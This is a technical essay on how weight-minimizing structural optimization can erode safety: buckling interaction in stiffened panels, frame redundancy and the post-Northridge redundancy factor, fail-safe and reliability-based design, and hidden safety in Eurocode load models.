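In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) tested the theory on five aluminium panels with blade-shaped ribs. They designed the panels, which had three geometries and followed two design philosophies, with VICONOPT, an optimization program based on the buckling of perfect structures. They then compressed each panel past first buckling until it collapsed, controlling how far it shortened rather than the load on it.

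In all five, buckling modes interacted significantly in the final failure. The team drew particular attention to a violent and unpredictable collapse that combined overall bowing with buckling of the ribs. This could happen even when the first ripples in the skin had pushed the panel the opposite way, so a panel's early movement was a poor guide to how it would fail.

Lillico and colleagues also tested a panel designed to avoid equal buckling loads. In VICONOPT, they assumed that the skin would ripple at 60 percent of the design load and that the panel would then continue to carry load with a less stiff skin. They also included an initial bow of 1/500 of the panel's length in either direction. The panel was 539 millimetres long, with a skin 1.0 millimetre thick and a design load of 69 kilonewtons. They built and tested four copies and compared the results with predictions from VICONOPT and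 from a more detailed finite-element model, which divides the panel into thousands of small pieces.

| Prediction or test | Side that the initial bow compresses more | Skin ripples at (kN) | Panel fails at (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICONOPT | Skin | 42.4 | above 68.3 |
| VICONOPT | Ribs | 52.5 | above 71.3 |
| Finite elements | Skin | 39.1 | 65.4 |
| Finite elements | Ribs | 45.9 | 78.8 |
| Test A | Skin | 37.0 | 72.0 |
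| Test B | Skin | 37.0 | 71.6 |
| Test C | Skin | 41.0 | 74.0 |
| Test D | Ribs | 46.0 | 77.0 |

All four panels exceeded the design load, by 4 to 12 percent. This is good evidence that an optimizer can produce a sound panel when its model includes a bow and the loss of stiffness after rippling. Failure could still be abrupt. The load the panel could carry dropped by 14 percent in test A and 68 percent in test D.

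The close agreement is partly luck. As the skin ripples, the panel's centre of stiffness moves toward the ribs. In VICONOPT the load moves with it, but in the laboratory the load stayed where it was and bent the panel further. Lillico and colleagues think the program's stricter definition of failure made up for this. The finite-element model also had to include permanent yielding of the aluminium. An elastic version, with slightly different supports and thicknesses, showed no failure below 83 kilonewtons for a bow that compressed the skin.

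### Including imperfections in the search

Bushnell spent decades developing PANDA2, a program that minimizes the weight of stiffened panels and cylinders and can account for imperfections. Bushnell (2007), in *Optimization of an Axially Compressed Ring and Stringer Stiffened Cylindrical Shell*, used it to design an aluminium cylinder 75 inches long and 50 inches across. When imperfections were ignored, the lightest design weighed 31.8 pounds for half the cylinder, and its overall buckling load was very close to at least one of its local buckling loads. Bushnell dismisses this design as impractical because nobody can build a perfect structure.

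When the analysis included a slight initial waviness in the shape of overall buckling, the weight rose to between 39.4 and 41.9 pounds, depending on how conservative the other assumptions were. In the lightest of these designs, the overall buckling load was about 1.9 times the design load, although PANDA2 had no requirement to separate the two kinds of buckling. The optimizer had to raise the overall buckling load well above the design load because a wavy cylinder bends more and more sharply as it approaches overall buckling, and the bending overstresses the skin and ribs.

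A buildable cylinder needs the extra 24 to 32 percent of weight. A common alternative is to treat the structure as perfect and design it for a much higher load. Bushnell tried this with double the load and got a design weighing 46.8 pounds. Modelling the imperfection therefore gave a lighter design than using a large safety factor, at least for this cylinder.

Equal buckling loads are not always a bad choice, even with this interaction. Byskov notes that the naive design may still be the best one after imperfections have reduced its strength. For the square tube, imperfections lower the peak capacity but don't necessarily shift the peak far. The serious mistake is to rely on the strength of the perfect tube.

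Designs optimized with imperfections included still need to be checked. Bushnell analysed the PANDA2 designs with STAGS, a separate finite-element program. This was a held-out check, because the optimizer had no access to the STAGS results during its search. For one design, the PANDA2 analysis had left out how the skin bends after it ripples locally. STAGS calculated a stress of 66.9 thousand pounds per square inch at about the design load, above the limit of 60 thousand. A version designed with local rippling included weighed about a pound more and collapsed at 1.13 times the design load. Bushnell recommends that version to users who do not plan to check their designs, but says they should still check them.

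An optimizer also protects only against the imperfections in its model, and their shape can matter as much as their size. *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids with Nearly Simultaneous Eigenmodes* (Triantafyllidis and Peek, 1992) found that most structures with nearly equal buckling loads are extremely sensitive to the shape of the imperfection. Finding the worst shape can be difficult, since the number of ways a truss can deform after buckling grows exponentially with the number of bars that buckle together. For the cylinder, Bushnell surveyed many wave patterns and concluded that the one PANDA2 chose was, for practical purposes, the most harmful. This held only when the program could make the imperfection shallower for shorter waves.

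The size of the imperfection depends on the builder, whom the designer may not yet know. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures*, a 1989 paper, treats the imperfection's shape as random and optimizes for reliability, which resembles calibrating a code. But the calculation needs a statistical description of the imperfections, which the paper had to assume.

The search can also go wrong. Lillico and colleagues gave VICONOPT more constraints than it could satisfy at once, and it violated different ones depending on the starting design. Some of the resulting panels fell well short of the design load. The team chose which panel to build, so the successful tests reflect their judgement as well as the program's output.

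### Whether code buckling curves cover these shapes

Structural codes do not let designers use the buckling load of a perfect column. The European steel code uses a set of curves to reduce a column's strength, allowing for an initial bow and for stresses left over from manufacture. When the yield load and the overall buckling load are equal, these curves allow between 47 and 73 percent of that load, depending on the type of section. Kouhia and colleagues' equation gives losses of similar size for the naive column. An optimizer working within the code therefore cannot count on the full strength of such a column.

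For thin-walled sections, the code excludes part of any wall that would buckle locally and applies the column curve to the remaining area. This approximately accounts for the interaction between local and overall buckling. Whether the reduction is large enough for a given shape depends on how well tests and detailed models have covered that shape. Minimizing weight tends to produce wide, thin walls, for which the reduction matters most.

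Knutsson and Nabavi (2026) modelled steel columns made from round tubes. For tubes with the thinnest walls, current rules switch to methods meant for shells, although the tubes behave more like columns. They found that this leads to both unsafe and inefficient designs. A search for the lightest tube would tend to pick the unsafe ones. An effective-area method and a reduction factor from the older British steel standard both came closer to the modelled strengths.

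*Design of Thin-Walled Steel Structures Susceptible to Interactive Buckling* (Alushi, 2025) describes a similar weakness in rectangular tubes, which are light and efficient but liable to fail early when local and overall buckling interact. Columns folded from thin sheet steel can also distort, with the edges of the section swinging in or out. According to a 2016 study, *local distortional global interaction in cold formed steel lipped channel column*, interaction among all three modes may greatly reduce the strength of these columns. The study compares a standard design method with tests of such columns.

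## Frames with few members, and the redundancy factor adopted after the Northridge earthquake

A frame can be much less safe than its individual members, even when the strength formula for each member is accurate. Fred Moses, an American structural engineer, argued in 1973 that checking members one at a time, as codes do, makes optimized structures riskier, because the safety factors for beams and columns do not account for many of them reaching their limits together. Dan Frangopol and others later found that optimization can also leave a structure with less redundancy and a smaller margin against overload than conventional design does.

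### The reliability of a whole frame

Suppose a frame has twenty members and collapses if any one of them fails, just as a chain fails when one link breaks. Engineers call this a series system. If each member has a probability P of failing, independently of the others, the frame fails with probability

Psys = 1 − (1 − P)²⁰

For small P this is very close to 20P. If each member has a β of 3.8, the frame's failure probability is about 14 in 10,000, which corresponds to a β of 2.98.

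In a less optimized frame, one member might be at full utilization and the other nineteen at 0.80. In the running example, those nineteen each have a β of 4.8 and add little risk, so the frame's β is 3.75. Every member passes its checks in both frames, but the optimized frame is about 17 times as likely to fail.

Treating the members as independent exaggerates the difference. The same snow or wind acts on many members of a frame at once, so their safety margins rise and fall together. Correlation measures how closely the margins move together, from 0 for unrelated margins to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 1, either all twenty members fail or none does, and the frame has the same β of 3.8 as each member.

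The running example lies between these extremes. If the same load acts on every member and only the strengths vary separately, the correlation between two margins is the load's share of the total variance. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, this is 0.198² / 0.222², or about 0.80. Averaging the chance of failure over all possible loads gives the frame a β of 3.19, so despite this correlation it is about ten times as likely to fail as a single member.

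Redundancy raises the frame's β because the loss of one member no longer brings down the whole frame. Suppose each member has an identical standby that takes over the full load if the first fails. If the two failed independently, the chance of losing both would be about 5 in a billion. But both face the same load, and a load heavy enough to break one often breaks the other, so the chance is about 13 in a million. A frame of twenty such pairs has a β of 3.70.

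| Twenty-member frame | Failure probability over 50 years | β of the frame |
|---|---|---|
| All at full utilization, independent | 14 in 10,000 | 2.98 |
| All at full utilization, one shared load | 7 in 10,000 | 3.19 |
| All at full utilization, one shared load, each with a standby | 1 in 10,000 | 3.70 |
| One at full utilization, nineteen at 0.80, independent | 9 in 100,000 | 3.75 |
| All at full utilization, fully correlated | 7 in 100,000 | 3.80 |

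Steel frames can also have redundancy without any spare members, because steel can yield a long way before it breaks. A beam of length L, fixed rigidly at both ends and carrying a load w per metre, has a bending moment of wL²/12 at the ends and half as much in the middle. If its bending strength is M throughout, the ends begin to yield at w = 12M/L². They then rotate like stiff hinges while still resisting the moment M, and the middle takes up the extra load until it yields as well, at w = 16M/L². The beam can therefore carry a third more load than when it first yields. In the running example, this reserve adds 1.3 to β.

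An optimizer that relies on the first calculation can make the middle of the beam half as strong as the ends, because the moment there is half as large. The beam then collapses at 12M/L² and has no reserve left, but a check based on first yielding would not show the loss.

### Fewer and larger steel frames

A moment frame resists sideways forces through rigid joints between its beams and columns. According to Structure magazine (2021), many older buildings had rigid joints wherever a beam met a column. Later, as labour became more expensive and larger steel sections became available, engineers concentrated the earthquake resistance in a few large elements. The remaining beams and columns had simpler joints and mainly carried weight.

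The change undermined an assumption behind the earthquake rules. Codes allow for damage to ordinary buildings in a severe earthquake. Engineers take the force that a building would experience if it stayed undamaged and divide it by a coefficient R, because yielding beams absorb energy. American provisions have used an R of 8 for special moment frames, the class with the strictest ductility rules, so these frames rely on yielding to survive forces far larger than those in the design calculation.

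American code committees draw on the recommended provisions of the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program (NEHRP), whose commentary explains why they allowed such a large reduction. The committees set the R values for special moment frames in the 1970s, when nearly every joint in a building helped to resist earthquakes and beams could yield one after another in many places. Economic pressure later led designers to support large areas of floor with only a few bays of rigid framing, a bay being the span between two neighbouring columns, but they kept the same R. The NEHRP commentary notes that modern concrete and masonry buildings also have far fewer walls than older ones.

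Designers had thus used a rule outside the conditions for which its number had been chosen. Ordinary competition on cost was enough to cause this, even without an optimization program, because the code set the required strength of a frame regardless of how many frames shared the load.

### Fractures in the Northridge earthquake

The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. Inspectors later found cracks at the welds between beams and columns in many steel-framed buildings of one to 26 storeys. Engineers had expected the beams to yield, but the connections broke with little or no yielding. An article in Structure magazine (2019) uses these frames as an example of how engineers can draw a partly true lesson from one earthquake and discover the mistake only in a later one.

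The connections followed the rules of the time. The SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of engineering and research organizations, investigated the damage with federal funding. According to its *State of the Art Report on Systems Performance of Steel Moment Frames*, designers routinely specified this type of connection from 1970 to 1994. The Uniform Building Code, the model code used in much of the western United States, prescribed it for earthquake resistance from 1985.

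Many people blamed the damage on efforts to save money. The California Seismic Safety Commission reported that most professional observers thought the main cause of unacceptable damage in the earthquake was a lack of thoroughness, redundancy and care. The Commission added that many quality problems seemed to have financial causes. Structure magazine's 2021 article links the damage more directly to a lack of redundancy, stating that it was concentrated in buildings that relied on a few large elements.

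SAC's own survey of damaged buildings only partly supports this explanation. It found no specific correlation between damage and the number of bays in each moment frame. However, connections that served larger floor areas had fractured more often. This would be expected if concentrating the resistance had put more demand on each connection, but it is weaker evidence than a clear difference between frames with few and many bays would be.

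The evidence that the connections were at fault is stronger. In interviews for the SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance*, engineers named welding practices, the steel and the weld metal among the key factors. All of them wanted stricter welding standards and a new connection design, but only some felt strongly that frames needed more redundancy. Song and Wen (2000), in *Structural Redundancy of Dual and Steel Moment Frame Systems Under Seismic Excitation*, also attributed the poor performance of structures at Northridge, and at Kobe, Japan, a year later, to brittle members and improper design.

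Beam size connects the two explanations. The early laboratory tests that gave engineers confidence in the connection used beams about 18 to 24 inches deep, but by 1994 designers were often specifying beams of 30 to 36 inches. Larger beams have thicker flanges, which need bigger welds with more room for flaws, and thick steel is more prone to brittle fracture. Designers who replaced many modest frames with a few large ones were therefore using the familiar connection at sizes beyond the tested range.

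The steel was also stronger than its specification. Sabelli and Uriz (2019), in *Braced Frames*, note that engineers had underestimated yield strengths in both moment frames and braced frames. This extra strength can make a frame less safe, because a stronger beam passes more force to its welds before it yields. If the beam is 20 percent stronger than expected and the weld is not, the weld may break first.

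Poor connections are the best explanation for the fractures. The move to fewer frames probably contributed by enlarging the beams, and it also made each fracture more serious. If a storey has two equal bays of rigid framing in one direction, losing one removes half its resistance in that direction, compared with a tenth if it has ten.

### Why the damaged frames stayed up

Tagawa, MacRae and Lowes (2004) point out in *Evaluations of 1D Simple Structural Models for 2D Steel Frame Structures* that few if any steel moment frames collapsed completely at Northridge or Kobe, despite the fractures. They suggest that other elements in these buildings kept resisting the earthquake and carrying weight after the connections failed.

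One possible source of this reserve is a column that runs continuously through several storeys. Tagawa and colleagues simulated a nine-storey structure whose storeys lost resistance as they moved further sideways. Without a continuous column, the movement grew without limit in the weakest storeys and the model collapsed. Adding an elastic column along the full height spread the movement more evenly, because one storey could not lean far without bending the column and moving the neighbouring storeys too. The model is much simpler than a real building, but the mechanism is plausible.

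Steel frames also had more strength than the earthquake forces required. Designers usually size moment frames to limit drift, the sideways movement between one floor and the next, and this stiffness limit leaves strength unused, as the sag limit does for floor beams. SAC's analysts studied several special steel frames and found that they first yielded at about two to three times the force the code required them to resist. A search for a lighter building could remove some of this extra strength by finding a stiffer layout that uses less steel.

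Concentrating earthquake resistance in a few frames can also endanger the rest of the building, which has to sway with them even though the designer did not count on it to resist the earthquake. NEHRP's commentary cites the Four Seasons building in Sherman Oaks, where the frame around the perimeter performed well but the floor slabs inside failed around their columns because they could not move as far as the frame. Six of the seven partial collapses in modern precast concrete parking structures appeared to begin with damage to the parts that carried only weight.

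### The redundancy factor

In 1997 the Uniform Building Code introduced a factor ρ that multiplied the earthquake force used in design. For buildings in areas of high earthquake risk, it was

ρ = 2 − 20 / (r√A)

where A is the ground floor area in square feet and r is the largest share of a storey's sideways force that a single element carries. The result could not fall below 1.0 or, for most kinds of structure, exceed 1.5.

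In a building with a floor area of 20,000 square feet, if one element carries a quarter of the storey's force, r is 0.25 and ρ is 1.43, so the designer has to provide for 43 percent more earthquake force. If the largest share is only a tenth, the formula gives 0.59, and the minimum of 1.0 applies. The increase disappears once r falls to 0.141, so eight elements sharing the force equally would avoid it.

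NEHRP, which adopted a similar factor in 1997, describes it as effectively lowering R for less redundant buildings. The purpose was to give owners a financial reason to spread the resistance over more elements. The Uniform Building Code measured r over the lower two-thirds of the building's height, while NEHRP measured it at the least redundant storey at any height, because buildings had failed at and above mid-height.

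Special moment frames had a stricter limit of 1.25. If the formula gave a higher value, the designer had to add bays until ρ fell to 1.25, instead of designing for the larger force. For the 20,000-square-foot building, this meant that no element could carry more than 19 percent of the storey's force. NEHRP used the same limit in areas of high risk and lowered it to 1.1 close to major faults.

The limit was necessary because a larger design force might not change these frames at all. Drift usually determines the size of the members, and the rules set ρ to 1.0 when calculating drift. A frame with twice the required strength needs no extra steel if the design force rises by 43 percent, so the penalty would give the designer no reason to add frames.

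For other structures, designers could often accept the penalty and provide the extra strength, but this added less safety than one might expect. In the running example, 30 percent more strength raises β by 1.2. Earthquake loads vary far more, with a coefficient of variation above 1 in the 1980 American study. If the coefficient is exactly 1 and the distribution is lognormal, the same extra strength raises β by only about 0.3. From that study's earthquake target of 1.75, this increase lowers the calculated failure probability over fifty years from 4 percent to 2 percent. This is a real improvement, but the extra strength does not create another path for the load.

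### Criticism and the later rule

The formula used only the force on an element and the floor area, and engineers were soon dissatisfied with it. *Redundancy of Dual and Steel Moment Frame Systems under Earthquakes* (Song and Wen, 2001) reports that they criticized it heavily. Using floor area is hard to justify in every case. If the building with four equal elements had only 5,000 square feet per floor, ρ would be 1.0, although losing one element would still remove a quarter of its resistance.

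NEHRP acknowledged that many other things matter, including the building's height, its resistance to twisting, the way it would collapse and the utilization of each element. A building with ten frames all exactly at their limits has the same r as one with ten frames that have strength to spare. The formula could therefore lead an optimizer to use more frames, but it could not prevent it from bringing them all to the limit together.

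In *Structural Reliability/Redundancy under Earthquakes*, Wen and Song (2002) tested the redundancy factor, ρ, on models of special moment frames and of dual systems, which combine frames with walls. The models had equal total strength but differed in their number of bays, layout of walls and ductility. Wen and Song calculated how each would respond to earthquake motions in three dimensions and how likely it was to fail. Layout had only a moderate effect on reliability, while ductility and three-dimensional motion could have a larger one. They concluded that ρ was inconsistent, generally giving too much weight to layout and too little to the other two.

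Correlation helps explain this result. All the frames in a building experience the same earthquake, and uncertainty about the shaking is much greater than uncertainty about the strength of ordinary steel. With a coefficient of variation of 1 for the load and 0.10 for the strength, the correlation between two members' margins is about 0.99. Extra members then provide little statistical protection, since shaking strong enough to overload one will probably overload the rest. Brittle welds are different because flaws can make one connection much weaker than another. Song (2001), in *Structural Redundancy of Dual and Steel Moment Frame Systems Under Seismic Excitation*, criticized the factor for ignoring whether members are brittle or ductile.

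Code writers later replaced the formula with a choice between two values of ρ, 1.0 and 1.3. S. K. Ghosh Associates' *Redundancy Coefficient* (2014) describes the test for choosing between them in ASCE 7, the American load standard. The designer assumes that one element of the earthquake-resisting system has failed and analyses what remains. If the storey loses no more than 33 percent of its strength and the building does not become extremely prone to twisting, ρ is 1.0; otherwise it is 1.3. The test applies to storeys that resist more than 35 percent of the total earthquake force at the base.

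A building can also qualify for a redundancy factor of 1.0 by inspection if its plan is regular and it has at least two bays of perimeter framing on each side. Four equal bays then resist force in each direction, and losing one removes about a quarter of the strength. If each side has only one bay, losing one removes half the strength and makes the building twist toward the side without a frame.

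The new test is closer to the ordinary meaning of redundancy because it is based on what happens after an element fails. But Liao, Wen and Foutch (2007), in *Evaluation of 3D Steel Moment Frames under Earthquake Excitations. II*, note that the 1.3 factor, as NEHRP proposed it in 2003, did not account for detailed layout, behaviour beyond yielding, or uncertainty in demand and capacity. They analysed nine arrangements of special moment frames in buildings five bays wide in each direction and proposed a factor that would give buildings with different degrees of redundancy equal reliability. Such a factor would suit optimization better because the required strength would depend more closely on the risk.

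A cost-minimizing search is also likely to stop at a sharp threshold, because redundancy beyond it does not reduce the design force any further. A design that loses 33 percent of its strength passes and one that loses 34 percent fails, although their risks are almost the same. If designing for the 30 percent higher force costs less than adding a frame, the search will leave the frame out.

Sabelli and Uriz report that costly new requirements for steel moment frames after Northridge made braced frames, which use diagonal members, more popular. The earthquake had shaken few braced buildings hard enough to test them, but in one, a four-storey office in North Hollywood built in 1986, most of the braces on the lowest level fractured. Designers had responded to a known weakness in moment frames by choosing a system that was cheaper under the new rules but had weaknesses of its own. Code writers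 later tightened the rules for braces and their connections as well.

### Designing for the loss of a member

An engineer can include redundancy in the search instead of adding a penalty afterwards. Fail-safe optimization looks for the lightest structure that still meets its requirements after specified damage, such as the loss of any one member. Redundancy has to be an explicit requirement because minimizing material inherently reduces it, as Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2025) explain in *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design*. The lightest truss designed for a single load and no damage usually has just enough bars to stand up.

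A truss with 20 members can lose one member in 20 ways and two in 190. Whiteside and colleagues cite a study of a truss with 272 possible members, which form 36,856 pairs. That search took about three hours and forty minutes with a simple static analysis and a method for setting aside damage cases that did not affect the design. Guidelines for preventing collapse recommend a more demanding dynamic analysis for most types of damage, which would multiply the computing time if the program had to repeat it for every case.

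Static analysis can miss a collapse because it ignores the motion that follows a sudden break. When a member breaks suddenly, the structure overshoots its new position and briefly strains the remaining members more than the same load would if it shifted slowly. Pretlove demonstrated this in the 1980s with two springs sharing a load. For some combinations of load and stiffness, the second spring survived the loss of the first in a static calculation but failed in a dynamic one. Whiteside and colleagues found that all current fail-safe optimization tools use static analysis, and that methods for choosing a fail-safe layout had not yet included the buckling of individual members, although tests have shown that such buckling can be critical in collapses.

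The definition of damage matters as much as the analysis. Whiteside and colleagues describe work by Kirby and others on structures that must survive the loss of any one bar. If the number of bars is unlimited, the best design approaches the ordinary non-redundant layout, with each solid bar replaced by a bundle of thin, nearly parallel ones, so losing one thin bar makes little difference. The design satisfies the requirement and would tolerate a crack in a single bar, but a vehicle or an explosion could destroy the whole bundle. Fairclough and colleagues later removed every bar within a damaged zone, which forces alternative load paths to be farther apart.

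The right amount of redundancy also depends on how likely unexpected damage is. In another study covered by the review, Da Silva and others gave each member of a truss a chance of failing for reasons outside the normal calculation, such as human error. They then minimized the construction cost plus the expected cost of failure. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the best design cost 2 percent more to build than the best design with no such failures, and the total expected cost rose by 18 percent. With a chance of 1 in 10, the best design cost 3.8 times as much to build, and the total expected cost rose to more than 15 times the original. Modest protection therefore cost little in this example, but the result depends on costs and probabilities that would be hard to estimate for a real building.

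### Designing for a probability of failure

Reliability-based optimization limits the probability of failure directly. Calculating a small probability at every step takes a lot of computation, because a program may have to simulate thousands of designs that survive to find a few that fail. Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory*, reduced the computation with a mathematical theory of rare events. At each step, their program tries ten random combinations of load and material properties. It gives more weight to the combinations closest to failure and uses them to estimate how moving material would change the probability of failure. Every twenty steps, a more accurate simulation corrects the estimate.

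They compared the resulting designs with others that the program had optimized for the same uncertain conditions without a limit on failure probability. The table shows how much of the available space each design filled with material and how often it failed in random simulations.

| Structure | Space filled, no reliability limit | Failure probability | Space filled, with limit | Failure probability |
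|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular beam | 31% | 16% | 65% | 0.9% |
| L-shaped beam | 26% | 1.58% | 28% | 0.12% |
| Three-dimensional cantilever | 19% | 4.7% | 23% | 1.2% |

One of the two L-shaped beams is 13 times as likely to fail as the other (β = 2.15 versus 3.04), although the safer beam uses only about 8 percent more material. The safer beam has extra inclined bars near the load and near the inner corner, where stress concentrates. In this case, the position of the material mattered much more than the amount. The rectangular beam, however, needed more than twice as much material to meet its target.

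These figures do not measure how unsafe a code-compliant building would be, because neither set of designs had to satisfy a code with partial factors. The L-shaped beam was counted as failing if a measure of its highest stress exceeded the yield strength, and the other two beams if they were too flexible. The targets were also modest, at 1 in 1,000 for the L-shaped beam and 1 in 100 for the others, and two of the three designs slightly missed them.

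A search that aims for a probability can also exploit errors in how the program calculates it. Maghazeh and colleagues designed the rectangular beam again with an older method, which approximates the curved boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as straight. This beam filled 48 percent of the space, considerably less than their own design. Its failure probability was supposed to be at most 1 percent, but a held-out check with 10,000 random simulations put it at 4 percent.

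## More accurate load models that lower safety

A designer can also save material without changing a structure's layout, by calculating its loads more accurately. Instead of reading the wind pressure off a national map, an engineer can analyse wind records from the site and test a scale model in a wind tunnel. The calculated load is usually lower, so the structure needs less strength to pass the same check. This can make the structure less safe, even though the engineer knows more about the wind. In *When advanced models can lead to lower safety* (2019), Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub questioned whether Eurocode designs based on more accurate models are as safe as before. In *Hidden safety in structural design codes* (2022), they developed a general method for measuring the effect and found that the more accurate wind model made structures less safe.

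The formulas in a code have to be simple enough for everyday use, and one number often has to serve a whole region, so code writers tend to choose values that overstate loads or understate strengths. This creates an extra margin, called hidden safety, that is not part of the partial factors or the definition of the characteristic values. Past calibrations did not account for it explicitly. This did no harm while designers kept using the same formulas, because each new code aimed to match the reliability of structures that already contained the hidden safety. A designer who switches to an accurate model but keeps the same partial factors loses the hidden safety.

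A better model also has smaller errors, so fewer structures end up much weaker than they should be. This raises reliability, so the net result depends on which effect is larger. In the running example, suppose the committee reached its β of 3.8 with a load formula that gives values 25 percent too high. If a designer replaces it with an unbiased formula but keeps the same partial factors, the ratio of median strength to median load falls from 2.32 to 1.86. β drops to about 2.8, and failure becomes about 36 times as likely.

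If the better model also cuts the load's coefficient of variation from 0.20 to 0.15, β recovers to about 3.5 with the same partial factors, and failure is still about four times as likely as intended. This assumes that the gap between the median and the characteristic load stays the same. If the designer derives a new characteristic load from the narrower distribution, the gap shrinks and β is only about 3.0.

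### Comparing designs made with different models

The check that a member must pass involves four models, each with its own partial factor:

γSd × S(γf × Lk) ≤ R(mk / γm) / γRd

Lk is the characteristic load, and the structural model S converts loads into forces in a member. The characteristic material strength is mk, and the resistance model R converts it into the strength of the member. The Eurocode merges the four factors into the two that designers see, γF = γf × γSd and γM = γm × γRd. Any of the four models can contain hidden safety.

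Teichgräber and colleagues begin with a portfolio of design situations in which engineers would use the new model. They size each structure so that it just passes the check, once with the code's model and once with the advanced one. This gives two strengths, PEC and Padv, whose ratio shows how much strength the new model saves. They then calculate the probability of failure, Pr(F), for both designs, using the same distributions of loads and strengths. These distributions are meant to contain only natural variability, without the errors of either model. The average for the code's designs becomes the target, and an extra factor γadd on the load has to satisfy

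average Pr(F | Padv(γadd)) = average Pr(F | PEC)

Errors in the distributions affect both sides of this equation similarly, so the comparison is fairly robust to them. But the results are sensitive to the estimates of each model's accuracy, which are hard to make because nobody knows the true value to compare the model's predictions with.

Teichgräber also formally defines hidden safety by comparing a design's failure probability as calculated from the code's own models with the probability calculated from natural variability alone. By this definition, hidden safety depends on the design situation as well as the model, so the same wind map can be conservative in one town and too low in another.

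### Wind loads in the Eurocode

The Eurocode calculates the characteristic wind pressure on a structure as a product of four terms:

qk = qb × ce × cf × csd

The map gives qb, the wind pressure in open country. The other terms adjust it for terrain and height (ce), for the shape of the structure (cf), and for gusts and vibration (csd). Teichgräber and colleagues considered replacing these terms with estimates from site wind records and wind-tunnel tests. They assumed these estimates were correct on average. Their portfolio covered six materials, including structural steel, timber and masonry, with varying proportions of wind load and permanent load.

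In the table, a true value of 0.8 means the code overstates that term. The scatter is the coefficient of variation of the ratio of true to calculated values.

| Term replaced | True value relative to code's, on average | Scatter with code's model | Scatter with advanced model | Required strength relative to code design | Failure probability relative to code design | Extra load factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
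| Wind pressure map | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 1.08 times | 1.01 |
| Terrain and height | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 84% | 3.05 times | 1.19 |
| Shape | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 92% | 1.50 times | 1.06 |
| Gusts and vibration | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.80 times | 0.97 |
| All four | | | | 62% | 4.22 times | 1.20 |

The code's designs had an average failure probability of 3 in 100,000 per year (β = 4.0). Replacing all four terms raised this to about 13 in 100,000 (β of about 3.7). An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load restored the original level. The required strength then averaged 70 percent of the code's, so most of the saving remained. Reliability can stay the same with less strength on average because an accurate model adds strength where the code underestimates the wind and removes it where the code overestimates it. The saving in material would be less than 30 percent, since limits on sagging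 and checks without wind still apply.

The map and the terrain term have the same average bias, but replacing the map hardly changes safety, while replacing the terrain term triples the probability of failure. The map is so imprecise that the reduction in scatter from better site data almost makes up for the lost bias. The code's terrain term is already fairly precise, so replacing it reduces scatter less and offsets less of the lost bias.

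Some of these figures are better supported than others. The team analysed at least 20 years of records from each of 265 German weather stations for the map and found an average ratio of 0.82, close to the assumed 0.8. They based the terrain term on estimates by the wind engineer Alan Davenport, and Teichgräber acknowledges finding no data to support them. The terrain term has the largest effect on safety but is one of the least certain, so the overall figure of 4.22 is best read as a rough estimate.

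Other researchers have found the same kind of bias in climate maps. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, used ratios of measured to mapped values for Germany that averaged 0.83 for wind and 0.71 for snow. Including this bias raised the average β of their portfolio only from 3.82 to between 3.90 and 3.98, partly because they gave floor loads more weight than wind and snow combined. It had a much larger effect on the best snow factor, which fell from 2.52 to between 1.80 and 1.96. The Eurocode recommends 1.5. These optima shift a lot with small changes in the assumptions, but a designer who replaced the snow map with accurate local data and kept the factor of 1.5 would probably fall well short of the target.

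### Traffic loads on bridges

Teichgräber applied the same comparison to 27 designs for reinforced concrete highway bridges, with one to three spans and light, medium or heavy traffic. The code represents traffic by a standard pattern of heavy axles and distributed loads, while the alternative simulated 100 years of traffic based on measurements from German motorways. Bridges designed with the simulation needed 29 percent less reinforcing steel on average, but their probability of failure was 6.8 orders of magnitude higher. The calculated probability typically rose from around 1 in 10 million billion per year to around 1 in a billion, which is still so low that gross errors matter far more than the choice of traffic model.

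Teichgräber and Straub (2022), in *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures*, used a simpler model of 10,000 hypothetical bridges. They set the coefficient of variation at 0.10 for strength and 0.08 for the largest traffic load in a year. True characteristic loads averaged 0.7 times the code's values, with a scatter of 0.2. Teichgräber and Straub assumed the simulation was right on average, with a scatter of 0.1, a figure based largely on their own judgement. The partial factors were 1.35 for load and 1.1 for strength.

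Bridges designed with the code's traffic model had an average failure probability of 4.9 in 100 million per year. For bridges designed with the simulation, it was 31 in 100 million, about six times as high, and the reliability index β fell from 5.3 to 5.0. Both probabilities are unrealistically low because the study left out other loads and the errors in the structural and strength models, so only the comparison means much.

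The increase is far smaller than for the 27 bridges, partly because the studies average differently. The mean over 10,000 bridges depends mostly on the weakest few, whose traffic the code has underestimated, and a more precise model helps those bridges. An average of orders of magnitude gives them no special weight and mainly reflects the lost bias.

### Why existing bridges lose less

Engineers also use advanced models to check old bridges that no longer meet the code. Teichgräber and Straub assumed that traffic loads on their hypothetical bridges had grown by 30 percent since construction, which raised the average failure probability to about 1 in 100,000 per year. They then reassessed each bridge with the simulation and passed it if the simulated load, including the increase, was no higher than the load its original designer had used.

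About 69 percent of the bridges passed. Their average failure probability was 1.7 in 100 million, lower than the original 4.9 in 100 million despite the heavier traffic. For the rejected bridges, the average was 3,500 in 100 million.

Existing bridges differ from new ones because they keep their surplus strength. When the simulation gives a low load for a new bridge, the designer removes strength until the bridge just passes, which eliminates all the hidden safety. If the simulated load for an existing bridge is 20 percent below the original design load, the bridge passes and keeps the surplus. Straub and Teichgräber, in *Thinking About Hidden Safety When Assessing Existing Structures*, describe reassessment as a way to separate better-than-average structures from below-average ones. But if an engineer strengthens a rejected bridge only until it just passes, that bridge has no surplus either.

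Reassessment separates safer bridges from less safe ones well only if the new model is clearly more precise than the old one. When the two models in the study were about equally precise, the accepted bridges could fall below the original safety target. Teichgräber and Straub consider this case rare, though they varied only one assumption at a time.

### Choosing among permitted methods

If a code permits several calculation methods, a designer can save money by using the one that requires the least strength. Engineers often choose a method because they know it or because it is quick, but a cost-minimizing search will select the least demanding one if the method is one of its variables.

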